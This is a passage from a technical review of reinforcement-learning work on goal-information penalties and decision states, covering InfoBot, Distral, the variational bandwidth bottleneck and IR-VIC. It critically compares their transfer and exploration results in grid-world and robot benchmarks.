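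In their 2010 paper, Van Dijk and colleagues argue for such subgoals on principle. They derive them only from the amount of information an agent needs, whereas other methods start from a designer's assumption about what makes a good subgoal, such as a doorway or a frequently visited state, and then search for states that fit it. They also note that researchers had hardly compared the existing methods with each other. Their paper contains no learning experiment, so it does not show that an agent with these subgoals learns faster.

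In the thesis, Van Dijk also calculated what an agent should remember about its goal when its memory can take only a few different values. Goals were grouped to share values so that the memory would be as informative as possible about the agent's actions. The boundaries between groups mostly followed the walls, and with six values in a six-room grid, the groups matched the rooms. An agent with this memory would know which room its goal was in but not the exact cell.

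To decide how many groups were best, van Dijk divided the information the memory held about the goal by the most it could hold. This ratio peaked at the number of rooms in regular grids of four, six and nine rooms. Because each goal belonged to exactly one group, however, the ratio depended only on how equal the groups were in size. In a grid with six rooms of unequal sizes, it peaked at seven groups, because splitting the largest room made the groups more equal. The match with the number of rooms is therefore weaker evidence of a natural division than it appears, though the groups' tendency to follow walls does not depend on this ratio.

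### Counting the information that later steps will need

The three-step algorithm accounts for future rewards but not for the information the agent will need later. It finds the way to act in each cell that needs the least information, without checking whether a different route would avoid the cells that need the most. *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011) examines this limitation for state information, I(S;A), which measures how closely an agent with a single task has to attend to its position.

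Their agent crosses a grid of 40 by 17 cells from west to east. At each step it jumps east, north-east or south-east, with a penalty of 1, or 10 if it lands in water. It can cross without landing in water on a strip of land in the north or on either of two rows of lily pads. A second strip of land, in the south, has water at its far end. Half of all jumps from a lily pad land one cell too far north or south, so an agent on the pads has to watch its position carefully. On land, several moves are usually equally good, so it can watch its position less closely.

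The one-step method had two flaws. First, it assumed that the agent visited all cells equally often, so it estimated that the best policy used 0.86 bits per step. With the visits that the policy actually produced, the figure was 1.07 bits. Second, the method could not account for how much attention each route would require later. Correcting the visits during the optimization therefore lowered the figure only slightly, to about 1.04 bits. The routes over the lily pads and over land took the same number of jumps, so the agent in the northern part of the grid was still equally likely to take either.

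Van Dijk and Polani corrected this by giving each state a long-term information cost:

I^π(s) = (information used at s) + (expected I^π of the next state).

With this cost in place of the one-step cost, the agent took the northern land route whenever it could. It used 0.78 bits per step, 25% less than before, and performed equally well. It used more information in its first five steps, when it had to make sure it reached the right path, but saved more than that later.

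A high value at a state can therefore mean that the agent uses more information there to make the rest of the journey simpler. The same applies to goal information. The six-room map comes from the one-step method, so some of its peaks might be in cells that an agent planning further ahead would avoid. The training update that Strouse and colleagues use already includes penalties for information used later. Looking ahead is not always better, though. Van Dijk and Polani's long-term penalty is a heuristic, and when information was penalized very heavily, the policies it produced needed slightly more information than the one-step policies did for the same performance.

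### When the penalty moves the decision states

Strouse and colleagues trained their agents on sampled episodes, so their policies are not exactly optimal. But because the policies are tables and there are only two goals, the KL divergence at each state can still be calculated without a neural estimate.

In the open 5×5 grid, reaching the correct top corner earned a reward of 1 and reaching the wrong one earned −1. Agents penalized for goal information, with a weight of 0.025, put off their turn, while agents given a bonus of the same weight revealed their goal at once. Agents with no weight on goal information learned a random mixture of the two patterns, which depended on how the table was initialized and which episodes they experienced, because the task's reward doesn't determine where such agents use their goal.

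To check that the difference mattered to an observer, Strouse and colleagues trained a second agent to reach the same goal, but it could learn which corner that was only by watching the first agent. This observer was a recurrent neural network, which has memory, and it received the first agent's position and move at each step. It took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the first agent had learned to hide its goal than when the first agent had learned to share it. When the first agent had been trained on reward alone, the observer's time was in between, but closer to the goal-sharing case. The comparison covered five trained agents of each kind and used the best of ten observers for each agent, so the 30% doesn't describe a typical observer.

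In the open grid, the penalty affected only which of the equally short routes the agent took. The key-and-door game tested whether an agent would also give up some reward to reduce the penalty. The agent knew which of two doors was the right one, but it had to pick up a key first and could carry only one. Each door had its own key near the agent's starting point, and a master key that opened both lay on a longer route. Unlike the master key, a door's own key revealed the agent's goal as soon as the agent picked it up.

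Strouse and colleagues used a weight of 0.25 here, ten times as large as in the grid. Agents that received a bonus for goal information, or had no weight on it, always took the short route. An observer with a shorter path to the doors then beat or tied with them in nearly every episode. About half of the penalized agents learned to fetch the master key, and the observer beat or tied with those agents much less than half the time. The penalized agents all had the same game, penalty and training procedure, so whether their first decision came at the keys or after the master key depended on the random initialization.

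Both experiments show that the penalty can move decision states as well as reveal them. A map of a penalized agent's decision states is therefore a poor guide to where an agent trained without the penalty uses its goal, even if both solve the task equally well. Finding where the second agent uses its goal requires measuring its own policy without changing its training.

### Exact results and large networks

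The six-room result refutes the general claim that decision states are doorways, because no estimation error could have produced it. It can't show how often large learned agents behave the same way. A network trained with a penalty may not reach the policy with the least goal information, and the key-and-door game shows that even a small table can end up with different solutions from one run to the next. These mazes are also unusually simple. The agent sees its exact position, and the goal stays fixed and comes from a known list.

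The calculation also grows quickly with the size of the maze. The thesis maze has roughly 675 cells, all of them possible goals, so it needs a table of about 1.8 million action probabilities. Doubling the number of cells would quadruple the size of the table. New goal information is even harder to calculate because it depends on the agent's history. With four possible moves, there are 1,024 sequences of five steps and about a trillion sequences of twenty. An agent that receives camera images may never see the same state twice.

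Researchers could still use small mazes to test the estimates that large agents require. They could train a network with a code in the six-room grid, calculate the exact goal information of its learned policy, and compare this with the network's own score at each cell. The comparison has to use the network's policy rather than the theoretical minimum, because otherwise a real difference in behaviour would look like an error in the estimate. If the score peaked in cells where the exact goal information was low, the first thing to check would be the mismatch between the code and its reference distribution.

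## Experiments on transfer to larger and unfamiliar tasks

Goyal and colleagues first used the penalty to help agents cope with larger mazes. They trained an agent with the penalty in small mazes, then ran the same policy in larger ones without further training. They expected the default behaviour it had learned to carry over.

### Training in small mazes and testing in large ones

Most of the tests use MiniGrid, an open-source package of grid worlds. The agent can turn left or right, move forward and open doors. It sees only a small square of cells in front of it and can't see through walls or closed doors, so its network includes a memory of earlier views. It earns a reward only if it reaches its target before time runs out. Random exploration almost never earns that reward in a large maze, so it would be useful if an agent trained in small mazes could also solve large ones.

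In the MultiRoom tasks, the agent starts at one end of a chain of rooms and has to reach a green square in the last one. Goyal and colleagues trained it with two rooms and tested it with ten or twelve. In the FindObj tasks, nine rooms form a three-by-three block. The agent starts in the middle room and has to find an object in one of the outer rooms. The number in a task's name is the room size including walls, so each room's floor is 3×3 cells in FindObjS5, 5×5 in S7 and 8×8 in S10. In both kinds of task, the goal input is the agent's relative distance to its target.

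The main baseline was a plain goal-conditioned agent trained with the same algorithm. The FindObj experiments also included an agent with InfoBot's encoder and code but no penalty (β = 0). After training on FindObjS5, the penalized agent succeeded in 81% of S7 mazes and 61% of S10 mazes, compared with 56% and 36% for the plain agent and 44% and 24% for the agent with β = 0. On these figures, the encoder alone made transfer worse, and the whole improvement came from the penalty. In mazes with ten small rooms, the penalized agent succeeded almost every time, while the plain agent solved fewer than half.

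Goyal and colleagues also used a version of MiniPacMan, a maze game with dead ends and more complicated branching. They trained agents in a 6×6 maze and tested them in an 11×11 one. The penalized agent reached its goal 64% of the time, averaged over three training runs. The next-best agent, which was given a curiosity bonus, reached it 47% of the time. The plain goal-conditioned agent with the same relative-distance input is a fairer comparison for the penalty, and it succeeded only 15% of the time. The experiment did not include an agent with β = 0, so some of the gain could come from the encoder rather than the penalty.

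### A later run with much lower scores

For each MiniGrid environment, Goyal and colleagues tried five values of β and reported the one with the largest improvement. This favours the penalized agent, since the plain agent has no β to choose. Even if all five values were equally good, picking the best result would raise the score by a little more than one standard deviation of the noise between runs, perhaps about 5 percentage points here. That is too little to explain a 25-point lead.

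A later paper raises a bigger problem for the FindObj result. *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* (Goyal, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) compared a new method with InfoBot on the same tasks, using five training runs for each agent and counting a success when the agent reached its goal within 500 steps. The two papers share four authors and describe almost identical networks.

| Agent trained on FindObjS5 | S7 (2019) | S10 (2019) | S7 (2020) | S10 (2020) |
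|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goal-conditioned agent | 56% | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| InfoBot with β = 0 | 44% | 24% | not tested | not tested |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% | 46% | 22% |
| Variational bandwidth bottleneck | not tested | not tested | 64% | 52% |

In the 2020 run, InfoBot's lead over the plain agent shrank to 6 points in S7 and disappeared in S10. Its scores were almost the same as those of the 2019 agent trained without the penalty (β = 0). The later paper does not comment on the difference. A difference in training mazes may explain it. The main text of *InfoBot* lists both S5 and S7 as training mazes, while the caption of its results table lists only S5. An agent that had also trained on S7 would do better in both test sizes. The 2019 table gives no error bars or number of training runs.

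InfoBot did keep a small lead in the chains of rooms. After training on two-room mazes, it solved 72% of six-room mazes and 55% of twelve-room mazes, compared with 66% and 49% for the plain agent. Together, the two papers suggest that the penalty probably helps transfer somewhat, but the large gains reported in 2019 are not reliable.

### Habits that work without the goal

Goyal and colleagues watched the penalized agents to find out why they transferred well. In the chains of rooms, the agents followed walls. In FindObj, they stayed near the centre of each room and went straight from doorway to doorway, which let them see whether a room contained the object.

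Both habits work without a goal. In a chain of rooms, there is only one way onwards from each room, so the agent never has to choose a door according to where its target is. FindObj does have a real fork in the middle room. But the object is visible once the agent is close enough, so an agent that visits the rooms in a fixed order will find it eventually. (In S10 the rooms are slightly wider than the agent's 7×7 view, which makes a quick look from the doorway less reliable.)

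Relying on the goal input probably hurts in a larger maze because the input often takes values that the agent never saw in training. For example, the centre of a neighbouring room is about four cells away in FindObjS5 but about nine in S10. A plain agent that has learned to react to the goal input may behave unpredictably when the values are unfamiliar. A penalized agent has learned to ignore the input most of the time, so these values do less damage.

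One of the rival agents in *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* shows that success in the chains of rooms depends little on the goal. This agent received its goal at random, about half the time, and still solved 60% of the six-room mazes and 41% of the twelve-room mazes, 6 to 8 percentage points below the plain agent, which always received its goal. In the S10 version of FindObj, which has a fork that the chains of rooms lack, random access cut the success rate from 24% to 12%.

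Better transfer is therefore evidence that goal-free habits help. It is weak evidence about whether the penalized agent uses its goal in the right places, because an agent with no decision states could follow the walls to the green square. Testing the map of decision states requires a task in which goal-free habits fail, or a direct comparison with exact goal information.

### Language instructions and stand-in goals

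In one InfoBot experiment, the agent is given a sentence describing a place it has to reach on a 10×10 map of grass and water with objects such as houses, trees and shapes. Some instructions are local and refer to a nearby object or a named one. Others are global, such as "go to the northernmost tree", and require comparing positions across the whole map. Goyal and colleagues tested the agents on new maps and instructions, measuring expected reward on a normalized scale. InfoBot scored 0.89 on local instructions and 0.81 on global ones, compared with 0.57 and 0.59 for a standard goal-conditioned network.

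Wall-following can't explain these gains, because the instruction determines where the agent has to stop. But this experiment again lacked an agent with β = 0. The standard network combined its summaries of the map and the instruction with a dot product, which is restrictive, so the encoder could be responsible for part of the improvement.

The Atari and robot-control results have to be interpreted differently because those tasks have no goal input. Goyal and colleagues instead stored states from which the agent predicted a high reward and drew one at random as the goal. With these goals, InfoBot learned faster than a standard agent on Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Breakout, and on several simulated walking robots. Agents given low-value states as goals, or trained with β = 0, did worse on the robot tasks.

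These experiments mostly measure how quickly an agent learns a single task. They used few training runs, from two to five, and for the robots Goyal and colleagues tuned β but did not tune the standard agent. A "decision state" here would be a state where the action depends on which high-value state was drawn from the store. Since the agent's reward is the same whichever state is drawn, the results provide very little evidence about where a real objective affects behaviour.

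### Learning a default policy shared between tasks

If the benefit comes from habits, one can also try to learn the habits directly. In 2017, Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, gave each task its own policy πᵢ and trained a separate "distilled" policy π0 to imitate all of them. Each task's policy received a penalty for departing from π0, so a habit that one task had discovered could spread to the others. The objective adds up, over tasks and time steps,

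r − c_KL · log [πᵢ(a|s)/π0(a|s)] − c_Ent · log πᵢ(a|s),

with later steps discounted. The first penalty averages to the KL divergence from the distilled policy. The last term rewards randomness, which keeps the agent exploring. Without it, if one task is much easier than the others, every policy can settle on the solution to the easy task before the hard ones have produced any reward.

For a fixed π0, the best policy for a task is proportional to

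π0(a|s)^α · exp[Q(s,a)/(c_KL + c_Ent)], where α = c_KL/(c_KL + c_Ent).

When c_Ent is zero, α is 1, and this has the same form as the best policy under InfoBot's penalty, with the task in place of the goal. The best distilled policy is then the average of the task policies, so it is the default policy, and the KL penalty measures goal information.

In a small example of such a habit, two rooms are joined by a corridor, and each task has its goal in a different random place. Because the state included the agent's previous move, the distilled policy could learn to keep going along the corridor in whichever direction the agent was already moving. An agent halfway along the corridor therefore matches the distilled policy, even though its direction originally depended on its goal. Including the previous move in the state removes goal information that earlier moves had already revealed, much as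 van Dijk and colleagues' measure of new goal information does.

Teh and colleagues then tested Distral in first-person 3D games. On eight mazes, its agents learned faster and scored higher than both agents trained separately on each maze and a single agent trained on all of them. They also did best on four navigation and memory tasks whose maps changed every episode. A shared default is useful only to the extent that the tasks have behaviour in common, and the eight laser-tag levels in the third set differed much more from each other. On these levels, Distral was not significantly better than separate training.

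### Choosing what to hide from the default policy

*Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, published in the same year as *InfoBot*, examines which inputs a default policy should receive. Hiding an input forces the default policy to average over it, so the KL term penalizes the agent for using that input. A default policy that receives every input can copy the agent, and then it no longer encourages behaviour that works in many contexts.

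The experiments used simulated bodies of increasing complexity: a jumping ball, a four-legged walker and a humanoid with 21 actuators. In most tasks, the best default policy received only information about the agent's own body, such as its joint angles. It sped up learning considerably when the reward was rare and the body was complex, but made little or no difference otherwise. This fits the idea that the default policy mainly supplies habits such as walking, which an agent with a complex body takes a long time to learn and needs whatever its target is.

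A four-legged walker also learned to move a box to one of several targets faster with a default policy learned on an earlier task. The default policy helped more if it had learned to move boxes than if it had only learned to walk to targets, and more still if it also received the box's position. In these tests the default policy guided a new agent's training, whereas InfoBot's agents went into the larger mazes without further training.

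In one run of the four-legged walker, the KL divergence had clear peaks near the targets, where the walker had to stop and turn towards the next one. Between targets the walker walked normally and the divergence stayed low. The default policy in this run had no information about the task, so the divergence shows where any task information changed the walker's movements. The peaks look like decision states, but they do not separate the choice of the next target from the mechanics of slowing down near the current one.

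A test in 3D games separates the benefit of habits from that of goal information even more sharply. The agent had 648 possible actions, and one version of the default policy received no input. It could only learn which actions are generally more useful, such as moving forwards about 70% of the time and backwards about 10%. Training with this default still clearly outperformed the usual encouragement towards random actions, but the advantage disappeared with a smaller, hand-picked set of actions. A policy's divergence from such a default reflects everything the agent perceives, including walls and objects, so a penalty can improve learning a great deal without measuring goal information.

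### Deciding from the state whether to look at the goal

Because InfoBot's encoder reads the goal at every step before limiting how much of it gets through, the encoder itself can respond badly to goals unlike those in training. The variational bandwidth bottleneck avoids this by deciding whether to read the goal before accessing it. A small network takes only the state as input and outputs a probability d. With probability d, the encoder reads the goal and passes on an exact code. Otherwise, the agent draws a random code from the unit Gaussian without reading the goal.

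If each goal has its own code and the state leaves H bits of uncertainty about the goal, the code carries d·H bits of information on average. With two equally likely goals and d = 0.3, that is 0.3 bits.

The penalty is harder to calculate. An exact code puts all its probability on a single point, and the KL divergence of such a code from a Gaussian is infinite, so training needs an approximation. The formula printed in *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* can't be right, because it can be negative and a KL divergence can't. For example, with d = ½ and a code where the Gaussian's density is 0.1, the formula gives −0.51 nats. It is therefore unclear exactly how much the agents were penalized for reading their goals.

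The method transferred better than the alternatives tested. It solved 82% of the six-room mazes and 60% of the twelve-room mazes, compared with 72% and 55% for InfoBot, and its lead over InfoBot was larger on FindObj. An agent that could choose to reveal its goal as an ordinary action, with a small negative reward each time, solved only 57% and 43% of the same mazes.

The paper also reports that, in the twelve-room mazes, 76% of the new method's goal reads happened near a junction or doorway, compared with 60% for InfoBot. But InfoBot reads its goal at every step, so if both figures count reads in the same way, 60% is the share of time it spent near junctions or doorways. If the new agent spent its time similarly, it was about twice as likely to read its goal on a step in these areas as on a step elsewhere. That is a real preference, though weaker than the 76% figure suggests. Because these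 areas include both junctions and the cells in front of doorways, where the exact calculations found their peaks, this result can't show which of the two matters.

An agent may read its goal and then act as it would have without reading it. Because the agent decides whether to read the goal based only on the state, it cannot save its reads for unusual goals. Similarly, a driver who nearly always turns towards work at an intersection must either check the destination there every time or miss the turn on the rare day when the destination is different.

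The same paper reports average information scores for a navigation task of 4.45 bits per step for InfoBot and 3.92 for the new method, which read the goal on only 20% of steps. MiniGrid has seven actions, so each action can carry at most log₂ 7 (about 2.8) bits of information about the goal. If the navigation task was one of the MiniGrid tasks, at least 1.6 bits of InfoBot's score must come from goal information that stayed in the code and did not reach its actions, or from mismatch between the code and its reference distribution.

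### Goal codes on current benchmarks

More recent work uses OGBench, a benchmark of robot navigation and manipulation tasks in which agents learn from recorded data. This work trains and tests each agent in the same environment, so it does not repeat InfoBot's test in larger mazes, but it does show whether compressing the goal helps in tasks harder than grid worlds.

One method compared in *Dual Goal Representations* is an information bottleneck on a code that depends on the goal but not on the state. Across 13 tasks in which agents received exact positions, agents with the bottleneck averaged 35% success, against 34% for agents that received the goal unchanged. The bottleneck's effect varied widely by task. It raised success from 52% to 90% when a robot arm had to move one cube, but lowered it from 47% to 34% when a four-legged robot had to dribble a ball.

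The bottleneck did worse on all seven tasks with camera images. In a medium-sized maze, for example, success fell from 66% to 18%. The bottleneck may not be the cause on two of these tasks, both puzzles, because all the learned goal codes scored zero, and so did an agent without a learned code when it processed the current image and the goal image separately. When that agent processed the two images together, its success rates on the two puzzles were 22% and 65%.

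In the middle room of FindObj, the agent needs to know which door to take, and in the next room it may need to know where the object is. A code that depends only on the goal has to contain both facts all the time. *DAGR* (2026) states formally that a goal-only code must preserve everything relevant to the best action in every state, while a code that also depends on the state can preserve different facts in different states. InfoBot's encoder receives the state, so it can do this. The poor results on OGBench therefore count against compressing the goal on its own, but not directly against InfoBot's penalty.

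Compression can also preserve the wrong facts. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* concerns systems in which one network chooses a nearby subgoal and another chooses the actions to reach it. Many such systems learn their goal code by predicting value, meaning how much reward the agent can expect. The paper calls a code Z "action-sufficient" if

I(A;G|S,Z) = 0,

where A is the best action. Once the state and the code are known, the goal then has nothing more to reveal about what to do.

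A code can predict value perfectly and still fail this condition. Suppose an agent on a line can step left or right, and its goal is equally likely to be one step away on either side. Its value depends only on the distance to the goal, which is the same in both cases, so a code that contains just the distance is enough to predict value exactly. But that code lacks the one bit the agent needs to choose a direction.

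To test this without estimation error, the same paper uses a 4×4 grid in which an agent picks up and places two cubes. The grid is small enough to compute the best actions and all the information quantities exactly. Across many codes, success was much more closely related to the loss of action information than to the loss of value information. A code that kept only the directions to the relevant positions, and not the distances, worked well.

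On OGBench, replacing a value-based code with one trained through the action-choosing network also raised success from 16% to 41% on a task with three cubes, and from 1% to 28% with four. On a camera-based cube task, success rose from 5% to 53%, though that result comes from only three training runs. Simpler agents without subgoals still did better on a two-cube task, where one reached 69%, compared with 42% for the improved system.

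For a goal bottleneck, the learning signal matters as well as the penalty on each bit. InfoBot trains its code through the agent's actions, so the agent loses reward if the code omits a fact it needs in order to act. A bottleneck attached to a value predictor lacks this protection. Its code could identify the states where the expected reward depends on the goal but miss a junction where two goals are equally far away in opposite directions, as in the T-maze.

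Even a perfect goal code may not improve performance much. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in a large maze with a four-legged robot. It used the same code for maze position as either the goal input or the state input, and success was 39.6 points higher when the code described the robot's current position than when it described the goal. With a second learning method, an exact code for the current position raised success from 80.8% to 89.9%, while the equivalent change to the goal had no clear effect. In this maze, performance was limited mainly by how well the robot could determine its own position, which a better or tighter goal code could do little to improve.

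## Experiments that reward an agent for visiting decision states

A penalized agent can also help train a different agent. In one set of experiments, Goyal and colleagues kept only the penalized agent's encoder and used it to score the states of new mazes. They then gave a new agent extra reward for visiting high-scoring states. This extra reward, called an exploration bonus, gives an agent something to learn from when the task's own reward is rare.

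### Turning the penalty into a bonus

After training in small mazes, Goyal and colleagues freeze the encoder's weights and discard the decoder. A new, untrained agent then starts in a new maze and learns to maximize

r = r_e + κ/√c(s) · KL(p(z|s,g) ‖ q),

where r_e is the task's own reward, c(s) counts the agent's visits to state s (starting at 1), and κ sets the size of the bonus. (Goyal and colleagues write β for this too, although it no longer sets the price of a bit.) The KL divergence is the same score that the first agent paid for, but it now has a plus sign.

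The first agent used its goal only where it had to, so high scores should mark the places where routes to different goals separate. An agent that moves at random is unlikely to get past several junctions in a row. If it earns a bonus at each junction, it can learn to go straight from one to the next and try every branch along the way. A trained encoder can recognise junctions in a new maze from its training on earlier ones, while most other exploration bonuses start from nothing in each new task.

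Dividing by √c(s) shrinks the bonus with each visit to a state, which discourages the agent from staying in one place to collect it. The bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first, and the first hundred bonuses add up to about 18.6 times the first. Without the KL divergence, the formula is an ordinary count-based bonus, κ/√c(s), which favours states the agent has rarely visited. The KL divergence gives some states more weight. If it is three times as large at one state as at another, the first state has the larger bonus until the agent has visited it nine times as often.

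Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a state with a score of zero gives no bonus, even on the first visit. If scores were zero everywhere except at junctions, the bonus would give the agent no reason to explore a long corridor beyond the last junction it had found. In practice, scores include the mismatch between the code and its reference distribution, which can keep them above zero. If that mismatch is similar everywhere, the bonus behaves much like a count-based bonus.

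### InfoBot's results in three and five rooms

Goyal and colleagues trained the encoder in chains of two rooms, then trained new agents in chains of three and five smaller rooms. They compared the decision-state bonus with a count-based bonus, a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for seeing things it failed to predict, and VIME, which rewards it for observations that reduce its uncertainty about how the environment works.

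| Bonus | Success in three rooms | Success in five rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| VIME | 54% | 0% |
| Count-based | 95% | 0% |
| Curiosity | 95% | 54% |
| Decision-state (InfoBot) | 90% | 85% |

The agent without a bonus never learned either task. With three rooms, the count-based and curiosity bonuses did slightly better than the decision-state bonus, but with five rooms the decision-state bonus did far better. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's experience with similar mazes.

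The table has no error bars and no comparison with an untrained encoder, which would give each view an arbitrary score. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the agent benefited from what the encoder had learned or whether any uneven weighting of the visit counts would have worked.

Two smaller tests have the same problem. In one, an encoder trained on the Atari game Seaquest supplied a bonus for agents learning other games, including Pong and Qbert. In the other, agents with the bonus visited a wider range of cells in the 11×11 MiniPacMan maze. Both tests compared the agents with a standard baseline, so they suggest that a bonus helped, but not that it helped because it rewarded visits to decision states.

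### Learning options without goals or rewards

Training InfoBot's encoder requires a family of tasks with goals and rewards. Modhe and colleagues wanted to find decision states without goals or rewards, so in IR-VIC they replaced the goal with an option, Ω, drawn at random for each 30-step episode. The options have no meaning at first, and the agent has to learn a different behaviour for each one.

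Modhe and colleagues build on variational intrinsic control (VIC), a method by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra. VIC trains an agent for empowerment, meaning the ability to reach many different states reliably. It measures this by how much the final state S_f reveals about the option:

I(Ω;S_f|S₀) = H(S_f|S₀) − H(S_f|Ω,S₀).

The first entropy is large if the agent's episodes end in many different places, and the second is small if a given option always leads to the same place. If an agent moved at random, both entropies would be high and equal, so its empowerment would be zero.

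To calculate this exactly, one would need the true probability of each option given the start and end of an episode. VIC instead trains a second network, q(Ω|S_f,S₀), to guess the option, and gives the agent the reward

log q(Ω|S_f,S₀) − log p(Ω),

where p(Ω) is the probability of drawing that option. With four equally likely options, the agent earns 2 bits if the network is certain of the right one and nothing if the network can only guess at random. The average reward is a lower bound on empowerment, because it falls short by the KL divergence of the true option probabilities from the network's guesses.

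IR-VIC subtracts a penalty for the option information in the agent's actions:

I(Ω;S_f|S₀) − β·Σ I(Ω;Aₜ|Sₜ,S₀), summed over the steps t.

The agent therefore has to end up in different places while consulting its option as little as possible. If two options lead through the same door and then separate, the agent does best to act the same way under both until it reaches the door. The option influences the action through the same kind of code as in InfoBot. States where the score stays high despite the penalty serve as subgoals.

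The policy and the encoder receive only the agent's partial view, so that the encoder can work in mazes it wasn't trained on. The network that predicts the option receives the agent's exact coordinates at the start and end. So although IR-VIC needs no goals or rewards, it does need this privileged information, but only in one maze.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Decision States for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, explains why the partial view matters. In first experiments with fully visible mazes, the method found no interpretable decision states. An agent with a complete map can choose its exit in the middle of a corridor, but an agent with a small view has more reason to wait until it sees the end. Van Dijk and colleagues found clear peaks in a fully visible grid, but they calculated the policy that needed the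 least goal information, which a trained agent may not find.

### Options that collapse

Training with both parts of the objective from the start worked poorly. In the earlier version of the work, Modhe and colleagues first trained the agent with β = 0 for about 8,000 episodes, then raised β steadily over about 8,000 more. This probably helped because the second network cannot tell the options apart early in training. If the agent changes its behaviour slightly in response to its option, it earns almost no reward but incurs the penalty immediately. It can therefore learn to ignore its option before it discovers that using it can earn reward.

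The agent also needed a small bonus for random actions. Without it, the policy became deterministic and learned no options.

Even with these precautions, the agent learned only a few distinct options, and the rest ended in the same places. Modhe and colleagues therefore started with two options and added more whenever the second network gave the correct option a probability above 0.75. The number rose from 2 to 4, 7, 11, 17, 26 and 32. For the transfer tests, they chose the point in training when the agent had reliably learned the most options.

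The lower bound on total goal information explains why the options can collapse at β = 1. In the later experiments with chains of rooms, training failed even at β = 0.1. The bound doesn't imply this failure, but the penalty applies to the score, which is usually higher than the information the actions need. With two options, the agent can gain at most 0.69 nats per episode. Over 30 steps, a penalty with β = 0.1 cancels that gain once the average score reaches 0.23 nats per step. A one-dimensional code with mean 1 for one option and −1 for the other scores 0.5 nats, so an agent that sent it at every step would do better to drop its options. With β = 0.01, the limit is 2.3 nats per step, which leaves much more room to learn.

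Modhe and colleagues tested values of β from 0.1 down to 0.000001, and zero. The best was 0.01, and lower values gave less useful bonuses. When β is very small, the penalty does little to remove option information that the agent's task doesn't require, so the score no longer separates the states where the option matters from the rest.

### Scoring states in a new maze

Once the options have formed, IR-VIC freezes the encoder and uses its score in the same bonus formula as InfoBot. The new agent has a goal but no option, so Modhe and colleagues average the score over options, treating them as equally likely in every state.

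This assumption can raise the bonus in places where the agent has already chosen, such as the arms of a T-maze. Modhe and colleagues mention that one could train another network to estimate the true probabilities, but they found the simple assumption worked well enough.

InfoBot doesn't have this problem because its formula uses the score for the agent's current goal. However, this means the same state can give a large bonus when the agent has an unusual goal that requires departing from the default, and a very small one when the goal is common.

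### The advantage in small rooms disappears

Modhe and colleagues tested their own version of InfoBot against IR-VIC and several simpler bonuses. They ran all the agents for about ten times as many steps as Goyal and colleagues had, and they describe the longer runs as important for good results. Each score below is an average with its standard error.

| Bonus | Three small rooms | Five small rooms | Six large rooms |
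|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | 99.7% ± 0.1 | 99.7% ± 0.1 | 86.8% ± 2.2 |
| Untrained encoder | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 98.8% ± 0.7 | 79.5% ± 5.2 |
| Hand-marked corners and doorways | not tested | not tested | 85.9% ± 3.0 |
| DIAYN | 99.7% ± 0.1 | 95.4% ± 4.1 | 0.1% ± 0.1 |
| InfoBot (new implementation) | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 79.1% ± 11.6 | 90.9% ± 1.2 |
| IR-VIC | 99.3% ± 0.3 | 99.4% ± 0.2 | 92.9% ± 1.2 |

(The conference proceedings give InfoBot's score in six large rooms as 9.9%. This is probably a misprint for 90.9%, the figure in the final preprint, because the text describes InfoBot as following IR-VIC "closely".)

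Agents trained with the count-based bonus now solved almost every maze, although that bonus had failed completely in Goyal and colleagues' five-room test. An untrained encoder did about as well as IR-VIC. InfoBot had the lowest average, but its runs varied widely, with a standard error of 11.6 points. If the average covers ten runs, as in the earlier version of the work, the standard deviation was about 37 points, and one or two runs probably failed almost completely.

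Longer training may explain why the count-based bonus recovered, but the two groups may also have counted visits differently. Goyal and colleagues counted a state's visits over all of training, while the earlier version of IR-VIC counted them within each episode, so every episode began with the full bonus. This could matter when the maze changes between episodes, because a count kept over all of training gradually removes the incentive to explore, even though the agent still has to find its way through each new layout. If the published version of IR-VIC also counted within episodes, part of the count-based agent's success may come from restarting the counts.

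The small rooms were also a poor place to test a decision-state bonus. A room of size 4 has a floor of at most 2×2 cells, so every cell is in a corner. Modhe and colleagues point out that a bonus for corners and doorways would be the same as a count-based bonus in such rooms.

Decision states may still have helped Goyal and colleagues' agents learn faster, since their runs were much shorter. A bonus that cut training time by nine-tenths would be useful even if agents with other bonuses eventually did as well. But a large difference at one early point in training is weak evidence that decision states speed up learning, especially as the new version of InfoBot did no better than simple counting in the same kind of maze.

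### Six large rooms

The rooms in the larger test were up to 25 cells wide, including walls, so the floor of a single room could contain 529 cells. The agent had to find a doorway in each room to reach the next one. IR-VIC and InfoBot had trained their encoders in chains of two rooms of size 10, which were much smaller than the spaces in this test.

The learned bonuses did best here. IR-VIC beat the count-based bonus by 6.1 percentage points (standard error about 2.5) and the untrained encoder by 13.4 points (standard error about 5.3). Both leads are about two and a half times their standard errors, so chance is a possible but not very likely explanation. The 2-point difference between IR-VIC and InfoBot is too small to show which is better.

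The untrained encoder is the most informative comparison because it has the same kind of network and also gives different weights to different views, but has learned nothing about mazes. Its average was lower than that of plain counting, which suggests that arbitrary weights don't help, so something in the trained encoder's scores probably helped.

But the standard errors don't cover every source of variation. Modhe and colleagues selected the trained encoder before measuring the final results. When they compared values of β, for example, they trained three encoders for each value and kept the best one. They made these choices using separate mazes, so they did not fit the encoder to the test mazes, but a typical encoder might have done worse.

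The earlier version of the work shows how sensitive the comparison is to such choices. It reports the same kind of test with rather different scores:

| Bonus in six large rooms | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based | 56.6% ± 9.0 | 86.8% ± 2.2 |
| InfoBot (new implementation) | 39.7% ± 11.0 | 90.9% ± 1.2 |
| IR-VIC | 85.5% ± 1.6 | 92.9% ± 1.2 |

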